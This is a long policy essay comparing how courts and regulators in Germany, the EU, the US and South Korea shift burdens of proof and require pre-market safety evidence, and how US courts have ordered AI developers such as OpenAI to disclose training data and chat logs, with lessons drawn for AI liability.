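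Rhein-Zeitung's *Auskunft bei Corona-Impfschäden?* explains that even when a drug caused the harm, the company is liable only if the drug's risks outweigh its benefits when it is used properly, or if its product information did not match the scientific knowledge of the time. To show either, the patient needs the company's data on side effects. She has a right to that data if there are indications that the drug harmed her, unless the company has an overriding interest in keeping it secret.

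Some courts made patients prove much of their case before they could get the data they needed to prove it. In August 2025, Munich's appeal court required a claimant seeking disclosure to show that the drug was more likely than not the cause (OLG München, *Mögliche Ansprüche wegen Impfschaden nach dem AMG (hier verneint)*, 2025).

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that standard on 9 March 2026. The claimant, Pia Aksoy, had permanently lost the hearing in her right ear three days after an AstraZeneca vaccination in 2021. According to taz's *BGH-Urteil zu Corona-Impfschäden*, the court held that a plausible link between the drug and the injury is enough for the right to information, and that a link can be plausible even if more evidence points against the drug than towards it. AstraZeneca's duty to provide information would cover all known side effects, not only hearing loss. ZDFheute's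 *Corona-Impfung* reported that the court did not decide whether the vaccine had injured Aksoy or whether she was entitled to damages. The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Koblenz.

This low threshold makes sense for obtaining information but would be hard to defend for awarding compensation. Doctors and vaccination centres in Germany administered almost 200 million doses, so some people will have fallen ill within days of an injection by coincidence. By the end of 2024 the authorities had received about 350,000 reports of suspected side effects, which Rhein-Zeitung described as reactions that occurred soon after a vaccination but were not necessarily caused by it.

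It is hard to say how often claimants succeed. Aksoy's lawyer, Volker Loeschner, estimated that about 5,000 vaccine lawsuits had been pending in Germany, but ZDFheute reported that the number was unknown. Two rulings from 2025 show how a claim can fail before the presumption of causation makes any difference:

- In LG Augsburg's *Kein Anspruch auf Schadensersatz, Schmerzensgeld und Auskunft nach Covid-19-Schutzimpfung* (2025), the court held that the EU's full approval of a vaccine binds civil courts on whether its benefits outweigh its risks.
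- In LG Aschaffenburg's *Endurteil v. 29.07.2025* (2025), the court held that a company is not liable for side effects that regulators knew about and accepted, as long as the product information mentioned them.

One claimant did better in 2024, when the appeal court in Bamberg ordered AstraZeneca to disclose what it knew about a clotting syndrome. The March 2026 ruling should make such orders more common. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that Hamm's appeal court has already reopened a case against BioNTech that a lower court had dismissed without hearing expert medical evidence.

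A claimant who gets the data still faces an expensive dispute over whether the vaccine did more good than harm across the whole population. taz expected Loeschner to need several experts. Aksoy has legal expenses insurance, but an insurer refused to pay for a man who wanted to sue a vaccine maker. In November 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned a Düsseldorf court's judgment in his dispute with the insurer, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Rechtsschutz bei möglichen Impfschäden?* (2026).

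Germany's Environmental Liability Act, in force since 1991, combines the same two tools. If an industrial plant could have caused the damage, the court presumes that it did, and the injured person can demand information from the operator and from the authorities. The operator can refuse if it has an overriding interest in secrecy. The presumption does not apply if the operator ran the plant properly, or if something else could have caused the damage.

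Courts have rarely applied this act, and German lawyers generally consider it of little practical importance. One reason is probably its exception for properly run plants. Pollution often comes from plants that comply with their permits, and then the neighbours must prove causation without the presumption. Courts could also end up rarely applying an AI law if its presumption did not apply to developers that had followed their own safety procedures.

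### Product design in California

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a construction worker was hurt while operating a loader on sloping ground. He argued, among other things, that the machine needed stabilising legs. California's Supreme Court ruled that a claimant can prove a design defect in two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

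The court gave the manufacturer the burden of persuasion, not just the burden of production. It reasoned that most of the evidence on the feasibility and cost of a safer design concerns technical matters that the manufacturer knows best. It made no special rule for business secrets, so judges handle them through ordinary protective orders, which limit who may see disclosed material.

In the medication case, the patient would have to show that the app's design led her to take the extra tablet. The companies would then have to justify letting the app answer dosing questions instead of referring patients to a pharmacist. They could point to patients who got correct advice at night when no pharmacy was open. The patient would not have to show that a better design existed, which the AI LEAD Act would normally require.

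Claimants in California still tend to present a safer design, because a jury that hears only the manufacturer's engineers may well believe them. The reversed burden decides the case only if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. Juries rarely explain their verdicts, so it is hard to know how often that happens.

Lawmakers and judges later excluded some products. In 1983 the legislature barred courts from weighing the risks of firearms against their benefits, a rule it repealed in 2002. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, partly out of concern that companies would otherwise delay new medicines or charge more for them.

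*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) made the reversed burden more important by limiting the consumer expectations test to products that ordinary users can judge from everyday experience, which leaves complicated designs to the risk-benefit test. Lawyers could argue for either test in a chatbot case. Most people can tell that an app should not contradict the leaflet, but few know how reliable a language model can be.

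Few other states followed *Barker*, although Alaska and Hawaii did. Most use tests closer to the Restatement's.

### Unexplained decisions at work

Workers whose employer sets pay by unclear criteria are in much the same position as people harmed by an opaque algorithm. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish company paid its workers individual supplements based on factors such as flexibility and training. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned on average 6.85 per cent more than the women, but nobody outside management could tell how the company had applied each factor.

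The EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women in a fairly large group earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that its pay practice does not discriminate. The employer therefore has to explain how it applies its pay criteria. The court did not require special proof for every factor, and it allowed employers to reward seniority without justifying it.

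EU legislation later extended the shifted burden to discrimination cases in general. The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive goes further by requiring an employer that has not met its duties to disclose pay information to prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. Member states had until June 2026 to apply this. An employee who can show that the employer broke these duties no longer needs statistics like the union's.

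A rejected job applicant often has little evidence of discrimination. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice to the German company Speech Design for the same type of job. Her qualifications matched the advertisement, but she was never invited to an interview. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. But a national court could consider a refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether the facts suggested discrimination.

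Meister still lost in 2013, when Germany's Federal Labour Court held that the company's silence did not raise a presumption of discrimination in her case. An optional inference like this one helps only claimants who already have other evidence, and Meister had nothing like the union's pay figures.

### Data breaches

In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, and data on millions of people appeared online. One of the people affected sued for about €500, claiming that she feared someone would misuse her data. In her case, C-340/21, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on who must prove what under the EU's data protection regulation.

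The agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The hack alone did not show that they were inadequate or make the agency liable, so the national court had to examine the measures. An agency or company can also avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the damage. The court did not specify how a defendant should protect security details that could help the next attacker. National procedure governs that question.

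Under this rule, the organisation must prove something close to reasonable care. This fits the regulation's general principle that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance, so a company without security records has a problem even before anyone sues. A similar rule for AI might require the app company to prove that its testing was appropriate, while accepting that even appropriate testing misses some dangerous answers.

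Claimants must still prove that the breach of the rules caused them damage. The Court of Justice accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, but the sums are small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a Facebook user who had lost control of their data. Few people would sue for that alone, so such claims depend on law firms or consumer groups that can combine thousands of them.

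### Sudden acceleration in South Korea

South Korea added a presumption to its Product Liability Act in 2018, after a humidifier disinfectant killed many people. The claimant must show that she was using the product normally, that the harm came from a cause within the manufacturer's actual control, and that such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect. The court must then presume that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, unless the manufacturer proves another cause.

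This resembles the US inference of a defect, but it is mandatory and also covers causation. The act applies to physical goods, however, so it would probably not cover an app that runs on a company's servers.

Lawsuits over cars that speed up on their own have been the most prominent test. In December 2022 a car driven by a grandmother in Gangneung accelerated and crashed, killing her 12-year-old grandson. The family sued the manufacturer, KG Mobility, for about 9.2 billion won. In May 2025 the court dismissed the claim, finding that she had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The car's data recorder indicated that the accelerator had been fully pressed.

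The presumption therefore gave the family little help. It applied only if the car was being used normally, so the family first had to prove that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal, which was the central dispute in the case. The main evidence came from a recorder that the manufacturer had installed. Lawmakers proposed bills named after the boy that would put more of the burden on carmakers.

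### When did a reversed burden make a difference?

| Rule | What triggers it | What the defendant must show | Business secrets | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process patents (US) | Substantial likelihood that the rival used the process, after reasonable efforts to find out | It used a different process | TRIPS requires courts to consider them | 47 citing decisions by 2020 |
| German drug law | The drug was capable of causing the harm | Something else was also capable of causing it | Company can refuse if it has an overriding interest | No overall count; claims often turn on other points |
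| German environmental law | The plant was capable of causing the damage | Proper operation, or another possible cause | Operator can refuse if it has an overriding interest | Rarely applied |
| California design defects | The design caused the injury | Benefits outweigh risks | Ordinary protective orders | Still in force, with exceptions; few other states followed |
| EU equal pay | Opaque pay system and lower average pay for women | Pay practice does not discriminate | No special rule in *Danfoss* | EU legislation extended it |
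| EU data security | Claim that poor security caused damage | Security measures were appropriate | Left to national procedure | Small awards |
| South Korean product liability | Normal use, manufacturer's control, harm unusual without a defect | Another cause | No special rule in the presumption | Gangneung family lost in 2025 |

A reversed burden seems to help most when the claimant can trigger it with facts visible from outside. The union in *Danfoss* needed only pay figures, and a claimant under *Barker* can often show from the accident itself that the design played a part. The Gangneung family had to settle the main dispute before the burden could shift, and so did German patients whose courts demanded proof of a probable link before ordering disclosure. The patient in the medication case is in a fairly good position if a screenshot and the leaflet are enough to trigger the rule.

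A reversed burden is easier to apply when the defendant must prove a specific fact. A factory can show which process it uses by opening its records to an expert, and an AI developer could similarly show which model version and which instructions produced a given answer. Proving that a design's benefits outweigh its risks requires much more judgement.

A reversed burden also partly replaces a duty to keep records, because the company needs its logs to defend itself, though it may prefer to keep only the logs that help its case.

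None of this evidence is strong. Published judgments come from the minority of disputes that don't settle, and a reversed burden may have its largest effect on companies that settle early or document their decisions more carefully. These areas of law also differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the burden of proof.

The 2026 drug ruling could still matter for AI cases in Germany, because the EU's new product liability rules leave open how "plausible" a claim must be for disclosure. If a German judge gave the word the same meaning as in drug law, the app company might have to hand over its test results even when the patient's case looked weaker than the company's. The Court of Justice could adopt a stricter meaning, because the word must mean the same thing in every member state.

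## What happened when companies had to show safety before selling?

Some laws require a company to produce evidence before it sells a product, which is close to what supporters of affirmative safety want for AI. US law has required this for drugs since 1938. Since 1972, it has also required it for pesticides in a form that lets the regulator refuse approval. The EU has required it for industrial chemicals since 2007, while US law long put the burden of proof for those chemicals on the regulator.

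### Drugs

The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to reject an application. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress removed the deadline, so a drug now stays off the market while its application is undecided. Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked and gave the FDA the power to change or stop their clinical trials.

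Congress passed the 1962 rules after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it out of US pharmacies under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that the new rules would not have stopped thalidomide. They argue that a company could have tested honestly and still missed the harm, because rats and mice mostly tolerate the drug in pregnancy, although rabbits do not.

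The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA had approved more than 3,400 of them based on safety alone, and it hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether they worked, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Companies had therefore been legally selling about three in ten of these drugs without good evidence that they worked.

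Delay favours a company whose drug is already on sale, because FDA policy lets the drug stay on the market until the agency decides. Five of these proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines. The FDA published its latest final decision, on a type of hormone tablet, on 27 May 2026, in a case with a 1976 file number.

A favourable decision can also be wrong and hard to undo. In the 1970s an expert panel reviewed phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines. According to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, the panel had fourteen studies, most of them paid for by the manufacturer, and only a few showed any benefit. The panel passed the drug anyway. The FDA proposed to remove it in November 2024, but Undark's *A Decongestant Debate That Won't Clear Up* (2026) reports apparent inaction since then.

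Opponents of such laws usually argue that they keep good products off the market. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year in the US from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already introduced. For the years after the law, the equation predicted about 41 a year, and he attributed the whole gap of 25 to the law. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and estimated that the net cost was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

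That conclusion rests on only 15 annual figures, and the equation cannot separate the law's effect from anything else that changed around 1962. Thalidomide, for example, might have made companies more cautious without any new law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is better evidence, since British companies had the same science and the same scare. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Britain had set up a voluntary safety check by then, so this compares a strict regime with a light one. The article also doesn't count any injuries the law prevented as benefits, because Peltzman treated drug safety separately.

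Later economists offered competing explanations for the decline, including that chemists had already found the easier drugs. They also noticed that it was mainly smaller US firms that had stopped developing new ones. *Peltzman Revisited*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines recent cases where regulators moved faster. It finds that easier approval of generic drugs discouraged some innovation but that lower prices more than made up for this, and that the quick approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Both results concern the harm from slow approval. They don't show that companies could have skipped the evidence, since the vaccine makers ran trials with tens of thousands of people. Whether regulators approve too much or too little depends partly on values, as an older Cato Institute essay concedes, so counting new drugs can't settle the question.

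### Industrial chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate industrial chemicals but left it to find the evidence. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could make a company test a chemical. If the EPA suspected a chemical but had no data, it could not easily get any. German patients who sued vaccine makers had the same problem.

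Few chemicals were tested or restricted. Stephenson (2006), in *Chemical Regulation*, told the Senate that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005), the agency had reviewed about 2 per cent of them itself and regulated only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power to restrict them. Companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year, usually without testing them for toxicity. The EPA used models to estimate their danger by comparing them with similar molecules, which the Government Accountability Office thought gave limited assurance. Defenders replied that the models' errors tended to be false alarms.

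Regulators faced a heavy burden even when evidence of harm was plentiful, as it was for asbestos. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the agency banned most products containing asbestos in July 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban, leaving only new uses prohibited.

The manufacturers won without having to show that asbestos was safe. The Act told the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately. The court held that the agency had chosen a ban without properly weighing milder measures or sufficiently studying what would replace asbestos. The concern about replacements is serious, because brakes made from a worse material might kill more drivers than the asbestos would. But the EPA now had to prove the harm, the inadequacy of each milder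 rule and the safety of other companies' substitutes. Rothschild (2024) writes that the law became a "dead letter" and that the agency gave up trying to prohibit chemicals under it. Congress dropped the least-burdensome test in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of the one type of asbestos still imported. National Law Review reports that the GAO still finds the EPA's management of chemical risks in need of attention on all five of the GAO's criteria.

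The EU's REACH regulation puts the burden on companies through a rule known as "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must first file a dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and larger quantities require more tests. The agency does not have to show a risk before it asks for data.

Many companies filed poor dossiers. A study by two German authorities found that only 31 per cent of high-volume chemicals had compliant dossiers, according to Food Packaging Forum. In 2019 the European Commission proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) must check from 5 to 20 per cent, according to the journal ALTEX (2019). By the end of 2025 the agency had checked 16,100 dossiers in 17 years, or 23.5 per cent of the total, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

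JD Supra reports that ECHA carried out 301 checks in 2023 and sent companies 251 decisions demanding more data. Some of those decisions may have come from earlier checks. In 2025 ECHA looked at 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of filing jointly, and almost all failed, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026). These numbers make the whole system look worse than it is, because ECHA picks dossiers it suspects of having gaps. The 31 per cent figure is a better guide, although it is several years old and covers only high-volume chemicals.

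A company with a deficient dossier can normally keep selling while it gathers the missing data, so in practice the EU rule has been closer to a requirement to file a dossier than to file a complete one. The rule still gives the EU regulator a record of each company's evidence, or lack of it, which the EPA went without for decades.

### Pesticides and the price of publication

Pesticide makers must send the EPA their test results before it will register a product. Those results are valuable to competitors. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A 1978 law let the EPA show most of this data to the public and rely on it when judging a rival's application. Monsanto sued, arguing that both practices took its property without compensation, which the US Constitution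 forbids.

The court agreed that the data could be property. Missouri law protected trade secrets, and a secret loses its value to its owner once competitors have it. Whether the government had *taken* the property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and those expectations changed as the law changed.

| Date of submission | What the law said about secrecy | Does disclosure take property? |
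|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide law was silent on safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential if the company marked them as such | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and the compensation scheme paid too little |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety data, and rivals could rely on it after ten years, or sooner for some data if they paid | No |

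Monsanto objected that, for data submitted after 1978, the government was making it give up property in exchange for permission to sell. The court answered that Monsanto knew the terms, wanted the commercial benefit of registration and had kept submitting data.

The Supreme Court's reasoning about the years before 1972 is weaker. A general criminal law already punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority, but the court did not read it as a promise to companies. It thought a firm in such a closely regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might one day publish its data. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented from this part, complaining that the majority had not established whether anyone outside the government knew how officials were using the data.

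Despite the promise of secrecy between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using or publishing its data. It could seek money, first through arbitration with the rival that used the data and then from the government. The trial judge had thought that the EPA's approval gave the public all the assurance it needed, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much the public should see.

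The 1978 law allowed disclosure of safety results but generally kept manufacturing processes secret unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without consent. A similar AI law would make public a developer's tests on dosing questions but not its weights. It would be safest to announce the disclosure rule before developers submit anything, because Environmental Law Reporter (1984) read the ruling as allowing a property claim only where the statute had promised confidentiality. Developers who challenge AI disclosure laws also raise objections that the pesticide case did not settle.

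### What would approval of AI systems require?

Drug, chemical and pesticide regulators all needed an agreed measure of harm, a test that predicts it, and enough staff to check what companies send in. AI has a measure of harm for some uses. An AI's answer about a drug dose, for example, can be checked against the drug's package leaflet, much as a dossier under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, covers named hazards such as damage to genes. People may agree that losing human control over AI would be terrible but disagree on what officials should measure beforehand. Regulators may not need complete agreement, though. Pesticide law requires the EPA to weigh health risks against economic and social benefits, and officials make that judgement every year.

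The larger problem is that tests predict harm less well for AI than for drugs. A drug trial predicts harm fairly well because the participants resemble later patients and the company sells the same compound that it tested. US law also makes it illegal to sell a pesticide whose composition differs from the registered one. AI developers often change a model after testing it, and their tests can come close to a drug trial's accuracy only for common harms such as bad dosing advice. Requiring a test that does not predict the harm, as animal tests might not have predicted thalidomide's, could reassure the public without protecting it.

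No US agency has a general power to block the release of an AI model. The FDA can refuse AI products that count as medical devices, which might include the medication app. METR and Apollo examine models with the developer's agreement and cannot block a release. A regulator for frontier models would have far fewer files to read than ECHA does, but each would be harder to judge, and much of the expertise needed to judge them is inside the companies that write them. The regulator would also have to decide early what to do about models already in use. The drug review suggests that if these models can stay on sale until officials reach a decision, some will remain on sale for decades.

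### Does approval protect a company in court?

John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after using Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. In June 2026, seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected his claim in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, which gave pesticide makers a complete defence against claims of this kind.

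Before it registers a pesticide, the EPA must find that the label contains every necessary warning. The manufacturer must use that label until the EPA approves or requires a change. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and earlier rulings had treated state tort law as such a requirement. The majority therefore concluded that the jury had demanded a warning that federal law did not allow Monsanto to add. It relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which gave similar protection to medical devices that had passed the FDA's full review before sale.

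The defence covers only what the regulator reviewed. In *Bates v. Dow* (2005), the court let farmers sue over Dow's claims that a herbicide was effective, because the EPA had not checked whether the product worked before registering it.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that Durnell's claim repeated Monsanto's existing duty under federal law to give adequate warnings. In her view, approving one company's label did not create a new federal requirement, and the ruling left an injured man without a remedy. The majority answered that companies must report new evidence of harm, that the EPA reviews each registration every 15 years, and that anyone may petition it to act sooner. Those safeguards work only if the agency acts, and the histories of phenylephrine and asbestos give reason to doubt that agencies will. In 2022, a federal appeals court had vacated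 the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, and the approved label still had no cancer warning.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling's reach. Dechert (2026) expects the same analysis to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which have similar statutes. The law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as covering health warnings that the EPA had assessed and decided not to require.

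For brand-name prescription drugs, approval is usually only partial evidence that the company took reasonable care. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an FDA-approved label because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission. In 2011, the court protected makers of generic drugs from such claims because they must copy the brand's label.

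Registering a chemical under REACH gives a company little protection in court, because registration does not include a finding by ECHA that the substance is safe.

Monsanto got its protection by submitting data to an agency that could have turned it down. Illinois SB 3444 would give AI developers broader protection in return for plans that no official has to approve.

If Congress copied the pesticide law for AI, and an agency approved the medication app's warning screen, the patient probably could not argue that the screen should have included more information. She could still argue that the answer was dangerous, unless the agency had also reviewed the app's answers.

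## What have courts made AI companies hand over?

Unlike pesticide makers, AI developers have no general duty to send their test results to a US regulator, so anyone who wants a developer's records usually has to sue and ask a judge for them. In copyright cases, judges have ordered OpenAI to hand over training data, tens of millions of chat logs and an executive's private journal. In injury lawsuits, the best-known orders concern a single user's chats, and disputes over internal safety records have barely begun.

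### What the rules allow

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party in federal court can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. In the medication case, the factor on access favours the patient, because only the companies have the logs and tests. The money at stake may count against her, since a hospital bill justifies much less searching than a claim worth billions.

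California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT injury cases are pending, have their own discovery statute, which also lets a judge refuse a request if the burden outweighs the likely usefulness.

A judge can make the party requesting evidence pay for part of the search. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case in which the bank's old emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate how useful the emails would be, then allowed the restoration but made the claimant pay some of the cost.

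Rule 37(e) deals with electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them. If nothing can replace the records and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable or deciding the case against that party. Before 2015, some federal courts let juries infer that lost records were unfavourable even if the party had only been careless.

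The duty to preserve evidence starts when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the app company routinely deletes conversations after 90 days and the patient first complains after 120 days, it has probably not broken this duty. If it deletes her log after receiving her lawyer's letter, it risks a sanction. The same reasoning should apply to a developer that discards an old model version, so a claimant's first letter should ask for that version as well as the chats.

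### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen and colleagues studied disputes over AI and other automated systems and found what they call a "Catch-22". The company does not have to produce material such as a test report until the claimant explains why she needs it, but she cannot explain that without having seen it. The company first argues that she has not shown a need. It may say that a general description of its method is enough, that its own studies already answer the question, or that a person made the decision and the software merely helped. It then argues that trade secrets, users' privacy or cost should keep the material closed even if she does show a need.

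TrueAllele is a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where it was disputed. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court thought the defence could assess the program from published articles and patent documents. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it.

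The defence in *Pickett* also had evidence from another case, in which a federal court had ordered disclosure of the code of FST, a different program based on the same method. An audit of that code found that FST ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA data. Nobody could have learned this from the description of the method, and the omission later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

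The figure of 21 out of 24 probably overstates the difficulty for an injured person. Those disputes were over forensic evidence, where the defence wanted to test a prosecution expert, and civil discovery is generally wider. But the same arguments appear in civil cases. When two Black homeowners accused the insurer State Farm of treating their claims with greater suspicion, the company admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools but argued that employees had decided each claim individually. That argument could stop the homeowners from suing on behalf of a class.

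UnitedHealth made a similar argument about a model that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital, but in that case the argument helped the claimants. The insurer had promised that physicians would make decisions about care, so the patients could argue that it broke its contract by relying on the model, and that claim went ahead.

Cen and colleagues propose a test for breaking the circle. The judge would first ask whether the claimant can prove her case with what she already has, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. Only a claimant who answers no and then yes would continue. The judge would then define a baseline, which is the minimum access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim, and allow her request if

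*benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline*

The claimant benefits from disclosure, while the company bears the risk. The company could still offer a substitute that serves the same purpose. In the medication case, the baseline might be permission to ask the patient's question many times, using the version that answered her. A request for the log of her conversation would pass easily, because the log is useful and disclosing it wouldn't harm the company.

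The first step of this test brings back part of the problem, because a judge has to predict whether records that no outsider has read could prove the claim. The measure of benefit is also odd. Cen and colleagues define it as what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access by other means. Replicating a frontier model is very expensive, so its weights would count as highly beneficial even in a case where they prove nothing. Yet Cen and colleagues expect a request for the weights to fail in their own hypothetical copyright case.

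### Training data

In January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give a dataset used to train GPT-4 to lawyers for a proposed class of authors, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that handing it over posed too many security problems. A month later OpenAI sought the evidence that Meta had produced in a separate copyright case, but a judge refused because the "broad swath of information" it requested was not proportional to its needs.

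The court in *Kadrey v. Meta* also limited discovery of training data. Cen and colleagues report that it found the raw dataset "massive" compared with the datasets Meta had used. A dataset's size can therefore help the company that built it limit discovery.

The New York Times got access to OpenAI's training data but struggled to use it. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated on a larger system) so that lawyers for the Times and the Daily News could search for their articles. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when all the programs and search results on one of the machines disappeared. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the machine. The Times could no longer rely on the results to show where its articles had been used.

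The news organisations then argued that OpenAI was best placed to search its own data. They served requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny, and OpenAI objected that there were nearly 500 million of them. OpenAI has since agreed to do more of the work in return for narrower requests.

The parties appear to have agreed on two methods. OpenAI searches its data for the web addresses of the publishers' articles and for six-word sequences from them. These searches can miss an article that another site paraphrased or quoted in short fragments. The six-word searches can also match stock phrases that many newspapers use, so some matches will need checking.

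A person injured by a chatbot could not easily use this approach, because it requires an original text to look for. The patient in the medication case could search for passages about missed doses of her drug and might find an outdated table. She would still have to show that this table, among billions of other passages, led the model to recommend two tablets.

### Chat logs

In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and "Temporary Chat" conversations, which don't appear in a user's history. The article raised concerns about victims of domestic abuse, who may have relied on deletion for their safety. That autumn the court stopped requiring OpenAI to preserve new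 logs, but the company had to keep what it had already saved.

The publishers first asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted, according to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered the whole sample in November. OpenAI had never explained why removing identifying details and relying on the existing protective order would not protect users well enough, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Must Produce 20 Million Chat Logs, Magistrate Judge Says* (2025).

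District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. The unrelated chats were found relevant for a reason specific to copyright. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for the original works, and a broad sample can show whether people use the chatbot as a substitute for them. On privacy, Stein relied on the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones investigators had tapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

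In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. She told the parties to agree first on how to remove identifying details, according to the order as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these lawsuits. If the three sets do not overlap, the publishers will receive 108 million logs, slightly fewer than they originally wanted.

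### Testimony, private papers and weights

In the March order, Wang also found that the witness OpenAI had to name to testify on its behalf "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that the objections and his answers had frustrated the examination. She ordered OpenAI to produce the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, which had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. In May, a court ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs three executives' testimony from Musk's case, according to *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026).

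These orders loosen the circle that Cen and colleagues describe, much as the FST audit did for the defence in *Pickett*, because claimants can use evidence from one lawsuit to work out what to request in the next. The Musk testimony was a small, identified set of documents, but OpenAI's failed request for Meta's evidence was not limited in that way. A claimant who wants evidence from another case would do better to request specific documents.

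None of these orders covers a model's weights, though some other court may have ordered a developer to produce them. The copyright plaintiffs have been able to pursue their claims through data, logs and testimony.

### The cases over deaths and mental illness

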